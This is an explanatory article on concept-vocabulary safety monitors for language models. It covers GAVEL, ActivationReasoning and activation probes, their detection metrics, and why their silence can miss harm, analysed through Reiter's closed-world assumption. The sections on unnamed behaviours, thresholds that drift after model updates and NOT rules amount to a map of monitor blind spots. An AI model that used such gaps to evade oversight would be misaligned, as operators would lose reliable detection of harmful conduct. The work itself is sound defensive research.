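# Concept-vocabulary monitors and the behaviors they cannot name

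## What a concept-vocabulary monitor is and when a behavior has no name

A concept-vocabulary monitor is a program that checks an AI system's conversations for a fixed list of named concepts, such as "making a threat" or "asking for payment". Detectors record which concepts are present, and logical rules determine whether that combination calls for an alarm. Researchers have proposed such monitors as a safeguard for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Many other monitors instead return one overall score for harm.

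People write the list and the rules in advance, so a model can behave harmfully in a way that neither covers. The monitor then usually raises no alarm, just as it would for a harmless conversation. The alarm can stay off for more than one reason, and an operator has to know the reason to fix the problem.

### Vocabulary, detectors, rules, verdict

The vocabulary is the list of concepts that the rules may mention. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026), for example, uses 23 concepts.

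Each concept has a detector, a classifier that gives the concept a score. Some detectors work from text and others from activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes text monitors, which use a second language model to read the monitored model's inputs and outputs, from activation monitors, or probes. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reuses numbers the monitored model has already computed, so it can score every token while that model is still writing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that researchers originally built probes to find out what information a network's layers hold and only later turned them into safety monitors.

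A concept counts as present when its score s is greater than a threshold τ, and as absent otherwise. In some configurations, *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) sets τ at three standard deviations above the mean score in the training data. The list of present and absent concepts is the conversation's concept profile. The rules are formulas over that profile, built with AND, OR and NOT, and the verdict is an alarm if at least one rule is true.

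An invented example shows the parts at work. An operator has a vocabulary of four concepts: making a threat, asking for payment, asking for personal information, and posing as a human. There are two rules:

- Rule 1 (extortion): making a threat AND asking for payment.
- Rule 2 (impersonation): posing as a human AND asking for personal information.

The next three conversations are all harmful. In the first, an assistant on a dating site pretends to be a person and asks a user for money to buy a plane ticket. In the second, an assistant that identifies itself as a chatbot collects donations and home addresses for a charity that does not exist. In the third, a debt-collection assistant demands payment and hints that the user's employer may hear about the debt. The threat detector scores this third conversation 0.42, below its threshold of 0.50.

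| Case | Making a threat | Asking for payment | Asking for personal information | Posing as a human | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating site | absent | present | absent | present | no alarm |
| False charity | absent | present | present | absent | no alarm |
| Debt collector | absent (score 0.42) | present | absent | absent | no alarm |

Four concepts allow 2⁴ = 16 different profiles. Rules 1 and 2 are each true for four profiles, and one profile satisfies both, so seven profiles raise an alarm and nine do not. After the detectors produce a profile, the monitor only checks which of these two groups it belongs to.

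### How good a detector is

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of cases containing the concept that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the concept that it flags anyway. A whole monitor has the same two rates, measured on harmful and harmless cases instead. Lowering a threshold never reduces either rate.

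Changing how strict the rules are has a similar effect, as Aswal and Hudelot's results show. Their concepts were 134 features learned from a small language model by a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A rule that blocked a prompt if any one feature fired anywhere in it caught 92.8% of harmful prompts but also blocked 91.2% of harmless ones. A rule that required every feature to fire caught nothing. Their best compromise, which required eight features to fire on the same token, caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and blocked 21.6% of harmless ones, which is still far too many for a public service. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* puts high recall at a low false positive rate above everything else because a monitor that blocks too many conversations makes the service unusable.

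Papers often report a third number, AUROC, which is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC contains no threshold, and this makes it a poor guide to what a deployed monitor will catch. Suppose every harmful case scores above 90% of the harmless cases but below the remaining 10%. The AUROC is then 0.90, yet a threshold that lets through only 5% false alarms catches no harm whatever, because it has to sit above all the harmful scores. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found something close to this in practice. Gao's activation monitor for AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.922 on a benchmark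 of attacks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. At the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. (Gao had fixed a minimum of 40 such cases beforehand and so treats the result as thinly supported.)

Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If a detector checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

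### Three reasons for silence

The monitor misses the dating-site assistant because no rule covers it. The assistant's profile, asking for payment while posing as a human, describes the behavior well enough, and few if any legitimate services would share it, but nobody included it among the seven. Adding rule 3, "posing as a human AND asking for payment", would fix this without a new detector or any training. Whoever writes the rule should check which harmless conversations have the same profile before switching it on.

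No such rule will help with the false charity. A real charity's assistant also asks for money and an address, and so does the checkout of any online shop. They all have the same profile, and the rules use only the profile, so a rule that stops the fraud also stops the real charity and the shops. The monitor lacks a concept, perhaps "misstating who receives the money". The operator has to define it, build a detector for it and then use it in a rule. With five concepts there are 32 possible profiles, and the false charity can have a different one from the real charity.

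A similar limit applies to training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model, a separate classifier that screens a language model's inputs and outputs for listed categories of harm. Its developers generated the training examples from a taxonomy of harms. A generator that receives only a broad category tends to produce a few typical examples, so the taxonomy's level of detail limits how completely the data can cover those harms.

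The debt collector conversation is a missed detection. The vocabulary contains "making a threat" and rule 1 covers this conduct, but the detector's score fell below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would catch this conversation but cause more false alarms elsewhere. Retraining the detector on a wider range of threats might work better. Unlike a missing rule or a missing concept, a missed detection is not a case of unnamed behavior, because the vocabulary included the name and a rule used it.

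The fix for a missed detection depends on its cause. Sometimes the threshold is out of date. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), ordinary updates to a language model change the false positive rate of a probe with a fixed threshold, while its AUROC barely changes. If an update lowers the scores, conversations like the debt collector's will fall below the old threshold. The operator can re-estimate the false positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts and then reset the threshold. In that study, re-estimating the rate this way caught most of the damaging updates.

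In other cases, no sensible threshold τ would help. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" fires instead. A monitor that relied on the general feature would miss that word. The paper also reports a comparison on 500 concepts in which five methods trained on labeled examples beat autoencoder features, so such methods look like the safer choice for concepts that people can name beforehand. Sparse autoencoders can instead be used to propose concepts that nobody had thought to name.

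A person can usually tell the three situations apart by filling in the profile by hand. If the hand-made profile satisfies an existing rule, a detector failed. If it satisfies no rule and no harmless conversation has the same profile, a rule is missing. If harmless conversations do have the same profile, the vocabulary is too coarse.

Real cases can be harder to classify. In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor in which a language model estimates the probability of each concept and a logic program applies the rules. They trace its errors to the concept estimates, gaps in the policy, the threshold for action, or the final rewriting of the answer. One of their test prompts asked how to obtain another person's official record. The monitor gave "harmful request" a probability of 0.060, and the rule for unsafe compliance came out at 0.006, far below the 0.5 threshold.

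Read literally, this is a missed detection, because "harmful request" was in the vocabulary. Chatterji and colleagues still propose new concepts, covering third-party records, whether the user has authorization, and whether the answer supplies a procedure. Treating the failure as a vocabulary gap seems more accurate, because the detector for a concept as broad as "harmful request" has to make the judgment that the rules were supposed to make. A gap in the vocabulary then looks like a detector error. Chatterji and colleagues also point out that the benchmark's label is open to dispute. The model had sent the user to the proper government office, which is arguably a safe answer, and if so, the monitor was right to raise no alarm.

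Finer vocabularies helped in the experiments, up to a point. When the vocabulary grew from 4 concepts to 16, with more detailed rules to match, the share of unsafe prompts that received harmful help fell from 2.0% to 0.5%. Increasing it to 24 concepts made no further difference. The test had only 200 unsafe prompts, so the improvement amounts to three fewer harmful answers.

### Why people still choose a fixed list

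The main attraction is that people can read the rules. When rule 1 fires, the operator can see which concepts triggered it, and an auditor can object to the rule before anyone deploys it. If the concepts already exist, the operator can change the policy by editing a line of text. Organizations can also exchange rules, and Rozenfeld and colleagues hope for a shared library of them, like those in network security.

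Network security has worked this way for decades. Roesch (1999) presented Snort, a free tool that compares network traffic with short rules describing the signatures of known attacks. Its rule language had fourteen option fields, such as the size of a packet or a string of bytes inside it, and a rule fired only if all of its tests held. Once someone had worked out an attack's signature, writing the rule took minutes, and for one newly announced attack, users had rules the same day. Adding a missing concept was more work than adding a missing rule, because a test that the fourteen fields could not express needed new program code. Roesch planned plug-in modules for a later version so that users could add their own keywords.

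Signatures still have much the same drawback. *SafeGuard* (2026) checks the applications on a computer against a database of known threats. It is highly accurate on threats in the database but offers no protection against others, a limitation its developers knowingly accepted. The alternative is to flag whatever departs from normal behavior, which can catch unknown threats but raises more false alarms and requires a reliable account of what is normal.

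The less of a policy people can spell out beforehand, the more an operator gives up by choosing explicit rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) estimates that, for AI agents in specialized domains, explicit symbolic rules could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks. The researchers classified each requirement themselves, and the estimate covers only requirements that somebody had already written down.

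## From activations to a verdict: two working monitors

Two research groups have published code for monitors that turn a language model's activations into a verdict. For their system, GAVEL, Rozenfeld and colleagues trained a detector for concepts they had chosen themselves. Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) assembled the concepts in *ActivationReasoning* from features that a sparse autoencoder had already learned. Both groups worked with small open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

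### How GAVEL detects a concept

GAVEL's 23 concepts fall into four groups. Seven are instructions to the user, such as Click/Enter and Send/Transfer. Three are tasks the model carries out, such as Create Content. Six are ways of behaving, such as Threaten and Masquerade as Human, and seven are topics, such as Taxation and Payment Tools. Rozenfeld and colleagues advise operators to start from one concrete misuse, name the few activities and topics that make it up, and then write the rule. The concepts added this way come from harms that someone had already thought of.

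For training, a language model wrote 300 short texts per concept. A typical text for Threaten is "You will regret this unless you pay me." When the researchers fed these texts to the monitored model without instructions, the activations often reflected the concept only weakly. They got better results by putting an instruction before each text, such as "Think about making threats while revising the following", and recording the activations while the model wrote its revision. Asking for a revision without naming the concept worked less well.

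GAVEL records the outputs of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token, it joins the outputs from a block of neighboring layers into one long vector. Layers 13 to 26 worked best on Mistral-7B, the model used in most of the experiments. Each of those 14 layers contributes 4,096 numbers, so each token's vector has 57,344. Attention outputs gave an average recall of 95.5% across the test categories, compared with 82.3% for activations from the other main component of each layer. The gap was much wider for racist content, at 100% versus 31%.

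A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order and keeps a running memory of it, turns these vectors into 23 probabilities, one per concept. The probabilities need not add up to 1, so it can detect several concepts at the same token. This happened in 54% of the test dialogues, although each training text illustrated only one concept. The detector adds 0.21 milliseconds per token to Mistral-7B's 31.8, an increase of less than 1%.

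### From concepts to an alarm

At each token t, GAVEL fills in a presence vector s from the most recent N tokens:

s_t[c] = 1 if concept c is present at one or more of those tokens, and 0 otherwise.

In the experiments, N usually covered the whole conversation. A concept that appears once therefore stays in the vector until the end. The vector also leaves out the order of events, so a model that builds trust and then asks for money has the same vector as one that does these things in the reverse order.

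Phishing means tricking people into giving up information or clicking a harmful link. GAVEL's rule for it is:

Create Content AND (Click/Enter OR Provide/Give OR Personal Information)

Three invented conversations show how it works. In the first, a user asks for a text message that seems to come from a bank and tells customers to follow a link and enter their account number. In the second, a running club asks for a newsletter with a race sign-up link. In the third, the model threatens someone over a debt and demands a transfer through a payment app.

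| Conversation | Create Content | Click/Enter | Provide/Give | Personal Information | Phishing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank message | present | present | present | present | true |
| Club newsletter | present | present | absent | absent | true |
| Threat over a debt | absent | absent | absent | absent | false |

The rule requires Create Content and at least one of the three concepts in parentheses. Read literally, it flags both the newsletter and the bank message. Whether it does so in practice depends on how narrowly the detector has learned Click/Enter.

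The debt conversation contains Threaten, Send/Transfer and Payment Tools, yet none of the other eight rules is true either. The tax-scam rule requires Taxation as well as Threaten, and the online-shopping rule requires Personal Information as well as Payment Tools and an instruction such as Send/Transfer. The vocabulary has the concepts needed to describe this extortion, but no rule covers it. If the model also mentioned the debtor's home address, the online-shopping rule would become true and raise the alarm under the wrong name.

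A small slip in a rule can also change its meaning. The GAVEL paper repeats the phishing rule in a more readable syntax, but uses "grant" where the formula has Provide/Give. Granting access is a separate concept in GAVEL's list, so the two versions would flag different conversations.

When a rule is true, the operator's chosen response follows: stopping the model, replacing its answer with a fixed text, or changing its activations to steer it away from the behavior. The experiments measured detection only. For operators who want to adjust a rule's sensitivity, Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a score for a rule that requires k concepts, the geometric mean of their probabilities:

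S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

With probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.05, the score is about 0.34, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.62. A single missed concept is enough to lower the whole rule's score substantially.

### GAVEL's results

The test covered nine kinds of misuse: phishing, malicious database queries, encouraging delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racist content, election propaganda, and tax, romance and online-shopping scams. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations, 50 of which were used to set thresholds. It also wrote 500 harmless conversations on closely related topics. For racism, these included questions about the culture and history of particular ethnic groups.

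GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99, and its average false positive rate on the related harmless conversations rounded to zero. Recall at the chosen thresholds was lower than the AUROC might suggest. The tax-scam rule, for instance, caught 86 of 100 scams. The researchers also trained a classifier on the same kind of activations to recognize whole categories of misuse. Its AUROC was nearly as good, at 0.97, but it flagged 7% of the harmless conversations on average and 35% of those related to phishing. Splitting behaviors into concepts seems to have helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

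The size of the reduction is less certain. The online-shopping rule has a false positive rate of 0.00 in the paper's main comparison, 0.04 in a comparison with GPT-4, and 0.14 in the experiment on attention outputs. Rozenfeld and colleagues also ran GAVEL on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections. The false positive rate was 0.008 on DialogueSum, a set of everyday dialogues between people, and 0.088 on UltraChat, a set of conversations with an AI assistant. UltraChat is closer to what a deployed monitor would process. Its higher rate may be partly because people often ask assistants to write things, and four of the nine rules depend on Create Content.

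GAVEL transferred well between languages. Trained only on English texts, it caught between 86% and 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin across the four categories tested.

### Building concepts from learned features

ActivationReasoning needs no new neural network for its concepts. Someone has already trained a sparse autoencoder on the model, and the task is to find which of its features correspond to a concept such as Bridge. From labeled examples, the system computes for each feature:

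difference = (average activation where the concept is present) − (average activation where it is absent)

The simplest kind of concept uses the one feature with the largest difference. A second kind takes the weighted average of several features with large differences, which helps when each feature captures only part of the concept. A third uses a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about feature values that ends in a probability. Trees can express combinations and exceptions. For example, a tree for hate speech could require features for slurs but exclude text where features for educational discussion are also active.

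The system normally sets each concept's threshold to maximize balanced accuracy on the labeled examples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of negative cases that the detector does not flag. Random guessing gives 50%.

The concepts above their thresholds become the starting facts for the rules. Helff and colleagues illustrate this with a concept that the dictionary may lack:

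Bridge AND San Francisco AND USA → Golden Gate Bridge

If a sentence activates the three concepts on the left, the system adds Golden Gate Bridge to the list of facts. It then goes through the rules again, because the new fact may satisfy another rule, and stops when a pass adds nothing. This procedure is called forward chaining. In a puzzle from the paper's tests, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. It takes five steps to conclude that Alex is not fast.

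Rules can thus extend a vocabulary to concepts that have no detector of their own. But, as with the false charity, they cannot add a distinction that the existing concepts lack. For example, San Francisco also has the Bay Bridge, and a sentence about it would activate the same three concepts.

On puzzles like the one about Alex, Llama-3.1-8B alone answered about half the true-or-false questions correctly, no better than guessing. With ActivationReasoning, it answered about 95% correctly, whether the proof took one step or five. The system received the puzzle's rules in logical form, so it did not have to extract them from the text. An instruction-tuned version of the same model did not improve when given those rules in structured form.

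Another test described the colors of train cars indirectly, as in "painted like a tomato". No single-feature baseline detected any of these colors. Concepts built from several features detected 93% of them on Llama and 91% on Gemma-2-9B, but on Gemma they detected "like a banana" as yellow only 12% of the time. So a concept with a good average score can still miss a particular phrasing.

The system adds proportionally more time than GAVEL does. On the train puzzles, it raised the time per question from 0.11 to 0.37 seconds, though this was much faster than having the model reason step by step in text.

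### Fourteen categories of unsafe text

The safety test used BeaverTails, a public dataset with labels for 14 categories of harm. Each rule maps one category to a single conclusion, for example "terrorism → unsafe", and together the rules amount to one long OR, so the results depend almost entirely on how well the system detects each category. Helff and colleagues compared their three kinds of concept with a baseline that used the most active autoencoder feature for each category.

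| Balanced accuracy (%) | Baseline feature | One feature | Several features | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 68.2 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| Terrorism and organized crime | 52.2 | 52.2 | 72.4 | 86.0 |
| Hate speech | 52.9 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 70.7 |
| Non-violent unethical behavior | 51.2 | 59.3 | 66.3 | 64.8 |
| Misinformation | 50.7 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 62.0 |
| Average of all 14 categories | 57.9 | 73.4 | 79.2 | 83.0 |

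Decision trees raised the average from 57.9% to 83.0%, a large improvement that still leaves many errors for a public service. If both error rates were equal, 83% would mean missing 17 of every 100 harmful texts and flagging 17 of every 100 harmless ones.

Misinformation and non-violent unethical behavior remained the weakest categories. The baseline was close to guessing on both, so Helff and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder has no features that match these categories well. The baseline alone is weak evidence for this, because it did just as poorly on terrorism, where the information was spread over several features and a decision tree reached 86.0%. For misinformation, the stronger evidence is that combining features also failed, with 51.1% for several features and 62.0% for a tree.

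A category can therefore be in both the vocabulary and the rules while the monitor still misses nearly all of it. Someone auditing only the text of the rules would not notice that the rule "misinformation → unsafe" seldom works. Changing the threshold cannot fix this kind of missed detection.

### Tests built around the rules

The main evaluations of both systems test behaviors that already had rules. GAVEL has nine rules for nine categories of misuse, and ActivationReasoning has 14 rules for 14 categories of harm. GAVEL's additional tests on outside benchmarks also do this, because an automatic tool first wrote concepts and rules from descriptions of those benchmarks. Good scores on such tests are evidence that the monitors recognize the behaviors on their lists, but they give little information about behaviors that nobody listed.

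A more direct test would delete one rule and run the monitor on the behavior that rule covered. For GAVEL, part of the result follows from the formulas. Racist content typically has the profile Create Content, Ethnoracial Identity and Spreading Hate Speech. Without the racism rule, that profile satisfies none of the other eight rules, so the monitor would raise no alarm unless other concepts were also present.

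For comparison, Rozenfeld and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service, which they describe as a classifier for violations such as hate and self-harm, on their nine categories. It was almost perfect on racist and anti-LGBTQ content. On tax, romance and online-shopping scams, encouragement of delusions, and election propaganda, its balanced accuracy was 50%, because it flagged practically nothing. Its false positive rate was zero in all these categories, so that measure didn't reveal the failures. The comparison favors GAVEL, which had rules written for each category, but it shows how sharply a list-based monitor's performance can fall outside its list.

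Rozenfeld and colleagues anticipate the objection that Boolean rules are too rigid for abstract behaviors. They consider having to define a violation exactly a strength, because safety-critical settings need definitions that people can inspect and audit. They also present GAVEL as a layer to run alongside content moderation and alignment training.

The case for explicit definitions holds only if the detectors respond to the concepts they are named after, and one of the paper's own comparisons raises doubts about this. GPT-4 judged the test conversations with and without the definitions behind GAVEL's rules. It flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations when given the definition of election propaganda, and none without it. GAVEL's rule for this category is Create Content AND Electoral Politics, which covers a neutral voter guide as well as propaganda and probably explains GPT-4's false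 alarms. GAVEL itself flagged only 1% of the harmless election conversations in this comparison, so its detectors apparently respond to something narrower than their names suggest.

The argument for layering monitors is sounder, as long as the monitors have different gaps. GAVEL caught most of the scams that OpenAI's moderation service missed, so an operator who ran both would catch more of them than with the moderation service alone. But both monitors would still miss a behavior that is on neither list.

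### How a missing detection becomes "absent"

GAVEL treats unstated concepts as absent, starting with its training labels. Each training text is labeled 1 for the concept it illustrates and 0 for the other 22, although nobody checked the text for those. "You will regret this unless you pay me" therefore counts as an example of Threaten and a counterexample of Send/Transfer, even though it demands money. The detector finds several concepts in many tokens, which suggests that it partly overcame this. When the monitor is running, concepts that score just below their thresholds are also treated as absent.

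ActivationReasoning discards information at two points. In the safety test it kept only the 32 most active features of each sentence and treated the rest as zero. It then computes the evidence for a concept with score a and threshold τ as:

evidence = max(a − τ, 0)

Any score at or below the threshold becomes zero. For a concept about a whole sentence, the score a is normally the average over the sentence's tokens, so a brief signal can disappear. For example, if a concept scores 3.0 on two tokens of a 30-token sentence and 0 on the others, the average is 0.2, and with a threshold of 0.5 the concept is marked absent. GAVEL's presence vector would keep such a signal if it passed the threshold at a single token, but this also creates more opportunities for false alarms.

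GAVEL also defaults to taking no action if none of its nine rules is true, as with the threat over a debt. In the BeaverTails test, no rule concludes "safe", so a text counts as safe whenever the system fails to derive "unsafe".

If a rule contains NOT, a missed detection can cause a false alarm. GAVEL's language allows NOT, but none of its nine published rules uses it. With only AND and OR, a missed detection can suppress an alarm but never cause one, because changing a concept from present to absent can't make a false rule true. An invented rule, "gives medical advice AND NOT recommends seeing a doctor", shows how NOT changes this. If the detector missed the recommendation, the monitor would raise a false alarm. It would also raise one if the model gave the advice before the recommendation, because GAVEL checks its rules as each token arrives.

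ActivationReasoning also allows NOT. Its appendix on semantics sets a concept to true "if and only if" the system detects it, so every undetected concept is false. A condition such as "NOT educational" would then hold whenever the detector failed to find educational content. The example rules in the paper's appendix avoid this problem by using NOT only in stated facts and in conclusions, such as "no zumpus is fast". The decision trees do have this problem. In the hate-speech tree described earlier, the system can flag a history lesson because it missed an educational feature, and someone reading the rules won't see the exception responsible because it is inside the concept.

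Helff and colleagues gave ActivationReasoning no "uncertain" option when it judged whether a text was unsafe, but they did include one in another experiment. That experiment used ProverQA, a set of logic problems in everyday language that ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given certain facts and rules. With ActivationReasoning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 92.8% of the easy problems and 70.8% of the hard ones correctly.

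## What a monitor concludes from silence: the closed-world assumption

When GAVEL or ActivationReasoning fails to detect a concept, it records the concept as false. A traveler reasons the same way when they find no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse in a timetable and conclude that there isn't one. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named this inference the closed-world assumption and gave it a formula. He also found that it can make a consistent database inconsistent. The formula makes it possible to work out how much of a monitor's "no alarm" the assumption justifies.

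### Reiter's formula

A ground atom is a simple statement about named things, such as "the agent deleted report.txt". A database entails an atom if the atom follows logically from its facts and rules. Reiter's assumption adds the negation of every ground atom that the database (DB) does not entail:

CWA(DB) = DB ∪ {¬A : A is a ground atom and DB does not entail A}

Under the alternative, the open-world assumption, an atom is false only if its negation follows from the database. If neither the atom nor its negation follows, the atom's truth value is unknown.

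Reiter proposed the closed-world assumption for a practical reason, to avoid having to store negative facts. In one of his examples, a school has four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. Its database holds four facts: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If someone asks who does not teach B, an open-world system returns no names, because nothing in the database rules out c or d teaching B. To get the expected answer, the school would also have to enter negative facts, eight in all, for the pairs among the 12 possible ones that are not already recorded. An AI agent's log would need far more. Five file operations and 1,000 files make 5,000 possible atoms, so a session that made 40 of them true would leave 4,960 negatives to record.

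Under the closed-world assumption, a system infers negative facts from the absence of positive ones, so it doesn't need to store them. Reiter showed that such a system can answer a query by looking up each atom separately and then combining the results. A concept monitor evaluates a rule in the same way.

Reiter cautioned that leaving out the negatives presumes "total knowledge about the domain being represented". If nobody knew whether teacher a taught student C, the school could not simply omit the pair. Reiter thought that most applications met this condition. An airline's timetable more or less meets it, because the airline decides which flights exist. But a concept detector measures something its operator does not control, and misses some of it, as GAVEL did with the tax scams.

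### Negation as failure

Working out everything that a database does not entail can take a lot of computation. In 1978, Clark introduced negation as failure, a procedure that needs less. *Deductive database theories* (Grant and Minker, 1989) describes how the system concludes "not A" when every attempt to prove A fails after a finite number of steps. For example, to decide whether an agent skipped a backup, the system tries to prove that the agent made one. If it runs out of facts and rules to try, it concludes that there was no backup.

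Clark justified this by treating each definition as complete. Suppose a database has two rules for "extortion": a threat with a demand for money, and a threat with a demand for a password. Each rule gives a sufficient condition, and the completed database adds that there are no others, so extortion occurs if and only if at least one of the two conditions holds. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a textbook section, applies the same idea to household wiring. Wire 1 is live if and only if wire 3 is live and switch 1 is up. The database has no clause establishing that switch 1 is up, so the completed database implies that wire 1 is dead. That conclusion is reliable only if someone has recorded every change of the switch.

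Negation as failure sometimes yields fewer conclusions than Reiter's formula. Take a database with no facts and two rules, "A if B" and "B if A". It entails neither A nor B, so Reiter's formula makes both false. Clark's procedure never finishes, because proving A requires proving B, which requires proving A. The difference doesn't matter for a monitor whose rules refer only to detector outputs, because those rules can't form a loop.

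### When closure contradicts the log

Suppose an agent's file tool uses a single log code, "removed", for two operations. An entry for report.txt then establishes only this:

deleted(report) OR archived(report)

The log does not entail that the agent deleted the report or that it archived the report, so closure adds both "not deleted" and "not archived". Together, these statements contradict the log entry. Reiter gave the same example with two unnamed atoms.

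In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the closed log would entail both an alarm and its absence. A monitor that stores one present-or-absent value per concept would not reveal the contradiction. It would mark both operations absent, so a rule that required "deleted OR archived" would come out false even though the log establishes that at least one of them happened.

Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database. A Horn rule has any number of conditions joined by AND but at most one conclusion, as in "if there is a threat and a demand for payment, then there is extortion". A model is a set of atoms that satisfies the whole database when those atoms are true and all others are false. Grant and Minker cite a 1976 theorem by van Emden and Kowalski that the atoms shared by all models of a Horn database themselves form a model. If every model contains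 a rule's conditions, every model must also contain its one conclusion, so the shared set still satisfies the rule. This smallest model contains exactly the atoms that the database entails. Closure negates only atoms outside it, so the smallest model satisfies the database and all the added negations together. ActivationReasoning's forward chaining builds this model step by step when the rules are Horn.

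The "removed" entry is not Horn, because it has two possible conclusions. Its models are {deleted}, {archived} and {deleted, archived}. No atom is in all three, so their intersection is the empty set, which is not a model of the entry.

Minker repaired the assumption in 1982. His generalized version adds "not A" only if A appears in no minimal model, meaning a model with no smaller model inside it. For the log entry, the minimal models are {deleted} and {archived}, so both operations remain undecided. "Emailed the report" appears in neither, so it is still false. A Horn database has one minimal model, so the result is the same as Reiter's.

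Minker's version can still imply too much. Suppose a second log shows that the agent archived the report. Now {archived} is the only minimal model, so the generalized assumption implies that the agent did not delete the report. But the agent may have archived a copy and then deleted the original, which is consistent with both logs. Grant and Minker give a similar abstract case and point out that a weaker assumption, derived from Clark's completion, leaves the second atom undecided. The weaker assumption seems better when missing a deletion would do serious harm.

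### Rules with and without NOT

The contradiction returns when a rule has NOT among its conditions. An example is the rule "if the agent deletes a file and NOT backs it up, raise an alarm", applied to a log that contains only a deletion. In classical logic, this rule is equivalent to "if the agent deletes a file, there is a backup or an alarm". The log and the rule together entail "backup or alarm", but they don't entail a backup or entail an alarm, so Reiter's formula makes both false, which contradicts "backup or alarm".

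The standard solution is to work in levels, and Grant and Minker call databases that permit this "stratified". The system first decides the concepts that appear under a NOT, treating any it can't establish as false, and then applies the rules that use them. In the example, it first concludes that there was no backup, then raises the alarm. Concept monitors usually work in this order anyway, because the detectors run before the rules. The method fails only if rules depend on each other's negation, as in "female if not male" and "male if not female", because neither concept can be decided before the other.

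Working in levels keeps the conclusions consistent, but it cannot restore a fact that the record lacks. Imagine a session in which an agent backs up a file of customer data and then deletes the original. The monitor has two rules:

- Rule 1: deleted AND customer data.
- Rule 2: deleted AND NOT backed up.

With a full record, rule 1 raises an alarm and rule 2 does not. The table shows what happens if the record lacks one of the three facts.

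| Missing from the record | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | alarm | no alarm |
| the deletion | missed alarm | no alarm |
| the customer data | missed alarm | no alarm |
| the backup | alarm | false alarm |

As in the medical-advice example, the false alarm occurred because a gap in the record made the NOT condition true. Rule 2 can also miss a real problem. If there had been no backup, a failure to detect the deletion would have prevented the alarm, and so would a false report of a backup. An operator who writes a rule with NOT therefore needs, above all, a reliable detector for the negated concept.

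### Three closures

An operator who reads "no alarm" as "nothing harmful happened" makes up to three assumptions. The first, closure over facts, is that a concept is absent if its detector did not report it. The second, closure over rules, is that a case is acceptable if it triggers no rule. The third, closure over the vocabulary, is that no property outside the monitor's vocabulary matters to the verdict.

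The three harmful conversations from the beginning each violate a different closure assumption. The detector missed the debt collector's threat, so closure over facts was wrong. The profile of the dating-site assistant was accurate, but closure over rules was wrong. In the false charity conversation, the vocabulary had no concept for misstating who receives the money.

Reiter's assumption covers only the facts. His formula ranges over a database's ground atoms, which exist only for the database's predicates, the counterparts of concepts. Grant and Minker's definition of a deductive database begins with a finite set of names and predicates. A property with no predicate has no atoms, so closure adds no negation for it. For example, the closed record of the false charity contains no statement that the charity is honest.

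The domain closure axiom in database theory requires every object in the database, such as a file or user, to have a name. It resembles closure over the vocabulary, but it does not require every property to have a name. A database could list every file on a server and still have no predicate for "confidential".

Closure over rules is easy to confuse with closure over facts because the wording of a rule can hide the difference. If the rules have "harmful" as their conclusion, then "conversation 7 is harmful" is an atom like any other, and Reiter's formula adds "conversation 7 is not harmful" when no rule yields it. This is justified only if his condition of total knowledge holds for "harmful", which would require the rules to cover every kind of harm, and few people would claim that of nine rules they had written. If the conclusion is "alarm" instead, the formula yields only that there was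 no alarm. Inferring no harm from no alarm is then left to the operator, who can see that this step needs its own argument.

A service cannot hold for review every conversation that raises no alarm. An operator can let these conversations through for that practical reason, without believing that they are harmless. The belief matters when a company counts them as safe in a report or uses them as harmless examples to train the next detector.

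*Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (Doing and Wisnesky, 2024) suggests a more careful way to put such claims. It argues that people seldom need closed-world reasoning as such, because most of its uses concern a particular table. Anyone can check the statement "No flight in this table goes from the United States to Belgium" without assuming anything about flights elsewhere. In the same way, when the monitor is silent, "none of the nine rules fired" is true whether or not the conversation was harmless.

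### Declaring part of a record complete

Reiter's assumption closes every predicate at once, but an operator often knows that one part of a record is complete and another is not. Motro in 1989 and Levy in 1996 developed formal ways to describe which parts of a database are complete. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* counts both among the "local" forms of the closed-world assumption. A completeness statement might be "the table contains every telephone number in the sales department". A number missing from the table is then not a sales number, but it could still belong to someone in accounting. Description logic has a related device, the closed predicate.

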